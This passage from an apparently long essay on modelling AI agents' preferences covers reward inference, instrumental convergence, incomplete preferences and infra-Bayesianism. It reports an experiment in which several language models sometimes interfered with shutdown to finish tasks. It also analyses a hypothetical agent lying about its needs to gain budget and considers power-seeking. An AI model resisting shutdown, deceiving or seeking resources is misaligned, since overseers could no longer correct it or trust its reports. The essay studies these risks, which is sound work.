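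Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if the behavioural model is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way, and opposite functions have a distance of 1.

| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Largest possible error in the inferred reward |
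|---|---|
| The agent's observed behaviour | As close to 1 as one likes |
| How much the agent discounts the future | At least 0.5 |
| How actions affect the environment | At least 0.5 |
| β, in the Boltzmann model | 0 |

The first row is easiest to understand for a Boltzmann agent that only slightly prefers X to Y. It might pick X 51% of the time, so an error of two percentage points could lower the observed frequency to 49% and reverse the inferred preference.

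Suppose the observer assumes that the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per month. Such an agent wouldn't care about gaining 900 on entering some state and losing 1,000 on leaving it a month later. The observer can therefore add this pair of rewards to the inferred function without changing any predicted choice. But if the agent's real discount factor is 0.91, the pair is worth 900 − 910 = −10 to it. Nothing in the agent's behaviour limits the size of the pair, so the observer could add a pair a thousand times larger, which would outweigh everything the agent does care about.

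Mistakes about the environment have a similar effect. If the observer thinks the supplier is late 20% of the time, they will calculate that a reward of 400 for lateness and a penalty of 100 for punctuality cancel out on average. If the supplier is really late 21% of the time, the average is a gain of 5.

An error in β, the parameter for how noisy the agent is, only multiplies all the inferred rewards by a constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The observer does have to be careful about what the agent believes and how far ahead the agent looks. Skalse and Abate leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that fitted GPT-4o's choices about money.

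These are worst cases, and an observer who prefers simple reward functions would not add a huge, pointless loan. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of the errors, as long as the true one is still allowed. For instance, a reward function that can only give values to the three discount outcomes cannot include the loan. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes attempts to improve the behavioural model instead, either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data.

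### Predicting a familiar choice

Predicting that the purchasing agent will sign X again next week, on the same terms, requires the least accurate model. The model only has to give the right choice, even if it gives the wrong reason. Skalse and Abate draw a similar distinction. An inferred reward function has to match an expert's real goals if it is used to learn what those goals are, but not if it is used only to imitate the expert.

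To predict a familiar choice, the modeller needs a model that has predicted similar choices well and in which the best option's expected utility exceeds the next best's by more than the model's usual error. The prediction becomes unreliable when the terms change, as with the agent that signs X after eight punctual deliveries in ten.

### Predicting a trade-off

Predicting how much of one thing an agent will give up for another requires the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose the fitted utilities are 10 for a punctual X, 7 for Y and 0 for a late X, and each could be wrong by 0.5. The ranking is certain, because both leads are well above 1. The credence at which the agent switches from Y to X is

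(u(Y) − u(late X)) / (u(punctual X) − u(late X))

In the model, this value is 0.7, but it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. So a modeller who is sure of the ranking may still be unable to predict what the agent will do when X's supplier is on time 75% of the time.

Errors about the agent's beliefs add to this. If the modeller's estimate of the agent's credence is off by 0.05, X's expected utility is off by another 0.5. The best check is to offer the agent choices close to the predicted switching point, since easy choices reveal little about where that point is. The tests should also use stakes similar in size to those in the conclusion, because a trade-off that holds for small gambles may not hold for large ones.

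### Inferring that an agent will seek resources

In 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. He called this instrumental convergence. Omohundro had made a similar argument earlier. If the argument is right, a modeller could predict resource-seeking without knowing the agent's final goal.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests this claim on an agent that maximises expected utility exactly, so approximation error does not affect the results. Gallow assumes that the agent's desires are sampled at random. Each possible world is equally likely to satisfy them, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Given any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring in resources.

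With more options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow does find some biases:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. An act with a predictable result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst, because averaging over many possible results pulls a score towards the middle.
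- It is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that if it keeps them, it can choose between a and b, and if it changes them, it will end up with a. Keeping them gives it the better of two random values, against one random value for changing them, so it keeps them two-thirds of the time.
- It is more likely to choose acts that can lead to more choices later. If a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game, the agent will wait on the first day 90% of the time.

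None of these biases is towards resources or survival. Acquiring resources can leave more to chance. Gallow also describes an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards more choices makes the agent more likely to play.

Gallow also points out that resources can be useful to an agent if it had them, even when the agent shouldn't try to get them. People often confuse these two claims. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work.

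His results depend on the list of outcomes. He lets each world include the agent's own choice because, he reasons, real agents can care about what they do. A shorter list may give a different answer. Suppose the purchasing agent cares only about which discount the firm gets, its present budget leads to one of the three end states, and a larger budget would let it choose any of them at no cost. If its ranking of the three is random, with no ties, the larger budget helps two-thirds of the time and never hurts. This makes the case for resource-seeking much stronger, but it depends on evidence that the agent cares only about end states and that the larger budget is free.

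Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value. Without knowing an agent's goals, an observer can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between a bigger budget and access to the firm's passwords, and which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney thinks the claim has more predictive value for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible, since an agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

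Even an agent that wants power may not want it very much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they also care somewhat about people elsewhere. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, which counts against goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. This dispute matters less for predicting what a particular system will do, because that depends on how the system responds when someone tries to change its goals.

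*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument, and suggests that some arguments for power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how a system is built. So a modeller who wants to infer that a particular agent will seek resources has to show that:

1. the agent values something that more resources would help it get, within the period that it cares about;
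2. it has some way of getting them and believes that it would work;
3. the expected gain exceeds the costs and risks, by the agent's own values;
4. no other option is better, and no rule that the agent follows forbids this one;
5. the model is accurate enough in this situation, which may be unlike any that anyone has tested.

Suppose the purchasing agent could try to get a larger budget by misreporting its needs. The effort lowers its utility by 0.5. It has a 60% chance of succeeding, which adds 2, and a 40% chance of being caught, which subtracts 3. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it doesn't try. If being caught subtracts only 1, the expected gain is 0.3 and it does try. But the modeller can rely on a difference of 0.3 only if the model's error is below 0.15 for each option, and the modeller may have no record of how the agent values being caught.

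### Guaranteeing safety under strong optimisation

The conclusion that requires the closest approximation is that nothing bad will happen when a powerful system searches a huge number of plans for the one with the highest fitted utility. That system could be the agent itself, if the modeller has inferred what it values and concluded that its favourite plan must be harmless. It could also be a new system that developers have told to maximise the fitted function.

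If the developers can prove that the fitted function is within e of what they want for every plan, the plan the system picks is at most 2e worse than the best one, however many plans there are. A bound on the average error gives no such guarantee, because the result depends on the largest errors.

Suppose the true values of a million plans are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so are the errors in their fitted values. The top plan's fitted value is about 6.9 on average, and its true value is about half that, 3.4. The search still finds a good plan, though it is worth less than the developers expected.

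Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the fitted function, which gives it a utility of 20 when its true value is −50. Such plans add only 0.007 to the average error. If the system chooses among ten random plans, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one of them is such a plan. If it uses the same function to choose among a million, about a hundred are, and it will almost certainly pick one of them, because the best of the others scores only about 7.

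Random testing is unlikely to reveal this problem, because a developer who checks 1,000 plans at random has a 90% chance of finding no flawed ones. Searching for high-scoring plans and examining those is a much better test, but only if the developer searches as thoroughly as the system will.

A guarantee is even harder to give when the function is inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that is meant to be small if and only if it would be safe to optimise the inferred reward instead of the true one. By that standard, even a tiny mistake about the agent's discounting or environment can rule out a guarantee, unless the developers have independent reasons to restrict what the reward function can be.

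## How to reason about an agent when the assumption fails

An agent that fails a test of expected utility theory may still satisfy most of the theory's axioms. A modeller can then replace the part that failed and keep the rest. A weaker model is less likely to be wrong about the agent, but it also rules out less behaviour, so it is better to give up only what the evidence requires.

### Several utility functions at once

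Suppose the purchasing agent cares about cost and reliability but has no exchange rate between them. It can choose from three contracts, each scored on both criteria, and higher scores are better.

| Contract | Cost score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | 5 |

The agent prefers Y to Z because Y is better on both cost and reliability. It has a preferential gap between X and Y because X is better on cost and Y is better on reliability. The model therefore predicts that the agent won't sign Z, but not whether it will sign X or Y.

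Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a model of this form fits any agent that satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity. For such an agent there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones, such as every delivery time from zero to thirty days.

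The theorem covers lotteries, so the model predicts more than a list of pairwise preferences would. Suppose a fourth contract scores 7 on cost and 4 on reliability. Neither X nor Y beats it on both scores, but a fair coin toss between X and Y averages 7.5 on cost and 4.5 on reliability, so the agent prefers the coin toss to the fourth contract. No weighting of the two scores makes the fourth contract the best.

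Adding up the scores gives X 12, Y 12 and Z 10. This sum agrees with every preference the agent has, but it also ranks X above Z, where the agent has a gap. The agent might sign Z if X and Z were the only contracts on offer. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), a draft of the same paper under a pseudonym, shows that a single function like this sum always exists under the theorem's conditions, but that nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it. The weights in the sum are also arbitrary. Doubling every reliability score would describe the same agent but put Y well ahead of X in the sum.

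The main objection to using a set of utility functions is that a large set predicts very little. If two contracts have random, independent scores, one beats the other on every score half the time with two scores, one time in 16 with five, and one time in 512 with ten. The set also doesn't connect one choice to the next, so predicting a series of trades requires another rule, such as Petersen's.

A modeller can also miss gaps in an agent's preferences when collecting the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from their choices, because they may choose differently next time. A person who fits a noisy utility function to a machine's choices can make the same mistake, as with the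 agent that had a gap between money and a car.

### Committees and markets

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses committees with vetoes, like the pair sharing a pizza, to model preferences with gaps. Wentworth argues that any preferences over a finite list of options can be modelled this way if they contain no cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for cost and reliability.

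Modelling the agent as a committee predicts more than modelling it as a set of utility functions, because a committee tends to keep what it has. If a cost department and a reliability department run the purchasing agent together, it will swap Z for Y, but it won't swap X for Y or Y for X. When the agent has no contract yet, the committee model, like the set, doesn't predict whether it will choose X or Y.

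Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but a market generally has no utility function of its own because its trades depend on how wealth is divided among the traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes a market for peppers and mushrooms where Alice's utility function leads her to spend twice as much on peppers as on mushrooms. Suppose Bob does the reverse, and together they own equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms.

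| Alice's share of the wealth | Value of a pepper inside the market | Would the market sell a few peppers for one mushroom each? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 mushrooms | No |
| 20% | 0.67 mushrooms | Yes |

The market owns the same goods in both rows, so no utility function over those goods predicts both answers. A modeller who knows Alice's wealth can easily predict both. When an AI agent's preferences seem to change for no reason, it is worth looking for a similar hidden variable, such as a memory file the agent carries between tasks.

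Wentworth handles every dependence on history by splitting states. If a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia, Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. But a modeller who keeps splitting states will end up with complete histories as outcomes, and a utility function over complete histories can fit any behaviour.

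Requiring unanimity can also make a committee miss gains. In the dialogue, an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom, and two mushrooms for one pepper. Accepting both offers would leave the system with an extra mushroom, but a system can refuse both without being open to a money pump.

In 2023, Wentworth withdrew his claim that such systems do nothing wrong, because of the argument about contracts that Thornley disputes. Wentworth and Lorell, who make that argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), assume that the members expect the same trades. If the cost department expects many cheap offers and the reliability department expects few, there may be no contract that both want to sign, though Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance between members might fix this.

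So the modeller should find out whether the parts of the system can make binding agreements. If a manager imposes a fixed exchange rate on the two departments, one utility function may be enough. If the parts are separate agents that can only veto each other, the committee is the better model. The committee model has only been worked out for choices without uncertainty, and *Why Subagents?* leaves the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem. A good fit doesn't show that the system contains subagents, because the argument concerns only which trades the system accepts.

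### Priorities that nothing outweighs

An agent that would pay any price to reduce the risk of a late oxygen delivery violates continuity. We can model it with lexicographic utilities, which are ranked in strict order of priority. The agent first compares its options by the expected value of one utility function, here one that rewards on-time delivery. It considers a second function, such as one that favours lower prices, only if the options tie on the first. We can then predict that the agent won't accept a higher risk for any discount, but will choose the cheaper of two equally safe suppliers.

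Benavoli and colleagues apply this idea to shutdown. They give obeying a shutdown instruction strict priority over everything else the agent does, because a valuable enough task could outweigh it if it had only a finite weight. They conclude that such an agent can shut down when told to, without trying to prevent or cause the instruction, and otherwise do its job competently. They suggest that a language model could give its developer's instructions the same priority over a user's. These are proposals for designing an agent, so a modeller would need evidence that a particular system has such priorities.

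Under strict priorities, a lower priority matters only when options tie on every higher one, and exact ties are rare. If one supplier is late 0.01% of the time and another 0.0099%, an agent that ranks punctuality strictly above price will pay any premium for the second. When every option carries a slightly different risk of lateness, price never affects the choice, and few real purchasing agents behave like that.

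Fixing this by letting the agent ignore small differences in risk, such as those below one in a million, can create a cycle in its preferences.

| Supplier | Risk of late delivery | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $300 |
| B | 0.8 in a million | $200 |
| C | 1.6 in a million | $100 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because each is cheaper than the one before and the extra risk is too small to count. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count. A money pump can therefore exploit the agent.

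A fixed cutoff avoids the cycle. If the agent treats every risk below one in a million as zero, it ranks B first, then A, then C. But a thousand orders from B carry a combined risk of about 800 in a million, so the modeller must specify whether the cutoff applies to each order or to all of them together.

An agent's behaviour also depends on whether its top priority is a result or its own conduct. An agent whose first priority is that nobody at the firm takes a bribe may start reading its colleagues' email, but one whose first priority is to take no bribes itself has no such reason to.

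### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

The next models keep a single utility function and replace the single probability distribution. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of choice for agents that dislike ambiguity. They weaken independence so that it applies only when the thing mixed into both options is a constant, the same in every state. They also assume that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Together with the theory's other axioms, this implies that the agent has a set C of probability distributions and values each act by its worst case:

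V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

Suppose contract X is again worth 10 if the supplier is punctual and 0 if it is late, and Y is worth 7 for certain. If the probability of punctual delivery is between 0.6 and 0.9, the worst-case expected value of X is 6. The agent therefore signs Y, although the midpoint, 0.75, would give X an expected value of 7.5.

A pessimist with a single credence of 0.6 that the supplier will be punctual would also sign Y. To distinguish the pessimist from the worst-case agent, the modeller can offer a reverse contract that is worth 10 if the supplier is late and 0 if it is punctual. The pessimist values this contract at 4, but the worst-case agent values it at only 1, because the probability of lateness could be as low as 0.1. If each is offered a choice between the contract and a certain 2, only the pessimist takes the contract.

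The rule depends entirely on the extreme probabilities in the set. In the example, the agent won't sign X until a punctual delivery is worth more than about 11.7. If the lowest probability in the set were 0.3, that threshold would be 23.3, and if it were 0, the agent would never sign. A modeller who has no basis for choosing the lowest probability can therefore produce almost any level of caution by changing it.

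Another problem is that evidence can leave your set of credences unchanged. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn with two balls, one white and the other either white or red. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, shows it to you and puts it back, and it is white every time. If your set contains every credence from 0 to 1 that the second ball is white, and you update each one by conditionalization, the set never changes. If you start with the range 0.1 to 0.9 instead, ten white draws move it to between about 0.991 and 0.9999. But then you have to exclude the extreme credences before you have any evidence.

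The rule can also make an agent miss a sure gain. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent's credence in a claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays £1.40 if the claim is true and loses £1 if it is false. A second bet pays £1.40 if the claim is false and loses £1 if it is true. Each has a worst-case expected value of 0.2 × 1.40 − 0.8 × 1 = −£0.52, so an agent that considers them separately refuses both. Together, they guarantee a profit of £0.40. The modeller therefore needs to know whether the agent evaluates its decisions separately or together.

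A more permissive rule accepts any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It accepts both X and Y in the example, so it predicts less than the worst-case rule. It suits an agent that has a gap between the contracts and shows no special dislike of unknown odds.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule ranks acts at a single moment. In 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended it to agents that learn, in a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. The theory addresses the problem that the world may be too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to be true.

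An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, one hypothesis might be that every weekday delivery has at least a 60% chance of being on time, whatever happens at weekends. The agent can learn to rely on this without being able to predict what happens at weekends. It then chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest under the worst distribution in the set for that policy.

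The theory also changes how the agent updates. For each distribution, the agent records what its plan would have earned in the cases it has ruled out. If it instead updated each distribution separately and forgot those cases, it could abandon a plan that looked best in advance. Suppose one distribution gives a port strike a probability of 0.4, and the agent's plan is worth 5 in that case. When the agent learns there is no strike, it gives the remaining cases a total weight of 0.6 and adds a constant 0.4 × 5 = 2. It compares worst cases only after doing this for every distribution. With Ellsberg's urn, the agent can then keep its bet with known odds after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, so it has no reason to pay to avoid the news.

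If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the agent can learn which without making an irreversible mistake, then in the long run it does about as well as the best result it could guarantee if it knew that hypothesis was true. This guarantee can be weak, because a hypothesis that rules out very little allows terrible worst cases. Keeping track of what would have happened also takes a lot of computation. The theory describes how an agent could learn well, so a modeller needs separate evidence that a trained system learns this way.

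### Credences that change with thought

An agent may also lack a single distribution because it hasn't finished thinking, as with the number that may or may not be prime. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, sets a standard for such an agent. Levine describes it as a stock market. Each day, the agent sets a price for every sentence of arithmetic, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonably fast program) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

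Suppose that each day the reasoner has to price a share that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7, and it can't calculate the digit in time. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the reasoner always paid 20 cents, a trader could keep selling it shares and gain an average of 10 cents on each. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must let its price approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

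In the limit, the prices converge to a coherent probability distribution, with provable sentences at $1 and disprovable ones at $0. The reasoner also learns to trust some theorems before it has proved them. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of each new one approaches $1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with random numbers, the reasoner would still meet it, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those days. We therefore can't use the theory to predict what the purchasing agent will believe by Friday. It also doesn't cover how the agent will act on its credences, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory is more useful for arguments about what a reasoner could eventually learn. Levine's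 example is a program that has to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before finding a proof either way.

### Thinking that has a price

A modeller who needs a prediction by a deadline can use a resource-rational model, in which the agent balances the quality of its decision against the cost of reaching it. It picks the method m that maximises

E[utility of the act that m chooses] − cost of using m

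The agent that bought service A got a value of 9, but a full search would have found B and C, together worth 14. If searching lowers utility by 6, the full search yields only 14 − 6 = 8, so the simple rule is better. If every service were ten times as valuable and searching still lowered utility by 6, the full search would yield 134 and the simple rule 90. The model therefore predicts that the agent will use the simple rule for small orders and the full search for large ones. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes AI systems built this way, which decide how precisely to calculate and put in more effort when more is at stake.

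*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends such models for human beings, whose mistakes are systematic and not just random. For example, people like a policy that saves 600 of 1,000 lives better when they are told that 600 people will survive than when they are told that 400 will die. One explanation is that weighing every feature of an outcome takes effort, so people consider the features that the description brings to mind. If a language model responds to wording in a similar way, more time to reason might reduce the effect, which a tester can check by varying the reasoning budget.

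The weakness of these models is that almost any mistake can look like a sensible way to save effort. If the modeller sets the penalty for thinking after seeing the agent's choices, they can describe a careless agent as one that is saving effort. Software is easier to model than people in this respect, because engineers can measure how much time and computation each method takes, though they still have to convert those amounts into units of the agent's utility. Choosing a method also takes effort, as does deciding how to choose, so the modeller has to leave some of that effort out of the model.

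Inferring both goals and mistakes from the same behaviour is also hard. Tan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases may omit important ones, and that learning the biases from data doesn't solve the problem. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that even a modeller who favours simple models can't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. The modeller needs independent evidence about what the agent wants or how it thinks.

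### Models limited to a role

An agent may satisfy every axiom within each of its roles but not across them. For example, the purchasing agent ranks X first when its instructions mention costs and Z first when they mention security. If we fit a separate utility function to each role, we can still use all of expected utility theory for choices within that role. But these functions don't predict what the agent will do when its instructions mention both costs and security, or when it gets a role nobody has tested.

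Tan and colleagues think designers could aim for this sort of agent, whose preferences are locally coherent but can't be represented by an overall utility function. They would judge an AI system by the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. These standards can also help a modeller. If developers trained the purchasing agent to behave like an honest procurement officer, the standards of that role may predict how it will treat an unusual bribe better than utilities fitted to its past contracts would. However, such predictions are only as reliable as the training.

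A modeller who divides an agent's roles too finely will have a separate utility function for every choice. To avoid this, the modeller should define each role by something visible before the agent chooses, such as the text of the instructions, and test the fitted function on new choices in the same role.

### Testing the behaviour itself

Answering a narrow question may not require a model of the agent's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a series of tasks. During an early task, they were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks.

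The experiment also found that most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt, which contains their own instructions, to take priority over what a user writes. Anyone who made the plausible assumption that language models follow this order would have predicted the opposite result. The three models named above all date from 2025, and their successors need to be tested separately.

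Direct tests can show that an agent sometimes interferes with shutdown, but they are much weaker evidence that it never will. If an agent allows shutdown in all of 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it interferes less than about 1% of the time. A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 cases of interference in 10,000 shutdowns. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the test, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

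### Agents as active predictors

Levine contrasts the expected-utility view with one from neuroscience, on which an agent is an active predictor. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over what it will observe, and it acts to make those observations come true. An animal whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and so it looks for warmth. The agent picks a policy π with a low expected free energy:

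F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), summing over every time step t

Here xₜ is what the agent observes at time t and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum measures how surprising the agent's observations will be relative to its goal. The second measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from those observations.

Suppose the purchasing agent's goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to a punctual delivery and 0.1 to a late one. The agent knows that its usual supplier is punctual 80% of the time. A new supplier is either always punctual or punctual half the time, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. The hidden state is how often the supplier is punctual.

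| Supplier | Expected surprise | Expected information | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| New | 0.655 | 0.216 | 0.439 |

The active predictor orders from the new supplier, although that supplier is less likely to deliver on time. An expected utility maximiser might do the same if it had many orders left, because it could use what it learned. The modeller can tell the two apart by their last order, when the maximiser would go back to the usual supplier but the active predictor would still try the new one, since it values information directly.

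If we remove the information term, the agent simply maximises expected utility, with log g(xₜ) as the utility of each observation. Levine notes that we can rewrite any bounded utility function over observations as a goal distribution. This rewriting adds no predictions, and a modeller who chooses g freely can fit as much behaviour as one who chooses utilities freely. An older objection is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should hide in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that a dark room may not match the agent's goals and offers nothing to learn.

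The view also allows for limited computation, because the agent picks the best belief from a simple family instead of calculating the exact one. For an agent whose behaviour changes with context, the modeller can let its instructions change g. This still models each role separately, so the same difficulty arises with roles that nobody has tested. Training a language model to predict text makes its predictions match the text. That isn't enough to make it an active predictor, which also changes the world to match its goals.

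### The order in which to try them

1. Test the behaviour directly if the question is narrow and the test is safe. No assumption about preferences is then necessary for situations like the test.
2. Separate the agent's roles. If one utility function and one probability distribution work within each role, use them there.
3. If the model still fails, vary the choices it gets wrong. Use a set of utility functions if small improvements don't settle a choice, and a committee if the agent also keeps whatever it has. Use strict priorities if no price the tester can offer changes the agent's mind. Use a set of probabilities if the agent undervalues both a contract and its reverse.
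4. Give the agent more time to think. If the violations shrink, try a resource-rational model with measured costs.
5. Try active prediction if the agent pays for information that it can't use.
6. Keep infra-Bayesianism and logical induction for questions about what a learning agent could achieve in the long run. They say too little about next week's contract.

When a set of utility functions or probabilities is the best available model, the modeller should check whether the conclusion holds for every member of the set. For the agent that could misreport its needs to get a larger budget, success adds 2 to its utility, being caught subtracts 3, and the effort subtracts 0.5. If p is the agent's probability of success, its expected gain from lying is 2p − 3(1 − p) − 0.5 = 5p − 3.5. If the set runs from 0.5 to 0.65, the gain is always negative, and the modeller can predict honesty without knowing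 p exactly. If it runs from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is positive for any p above 0.7. An agent that judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set would still report honestly, but an agent that accepts any act that is best for some p in the set might lie. The modeller then has to find out which rule the agent follows, or plan for the possibility that it will lie.
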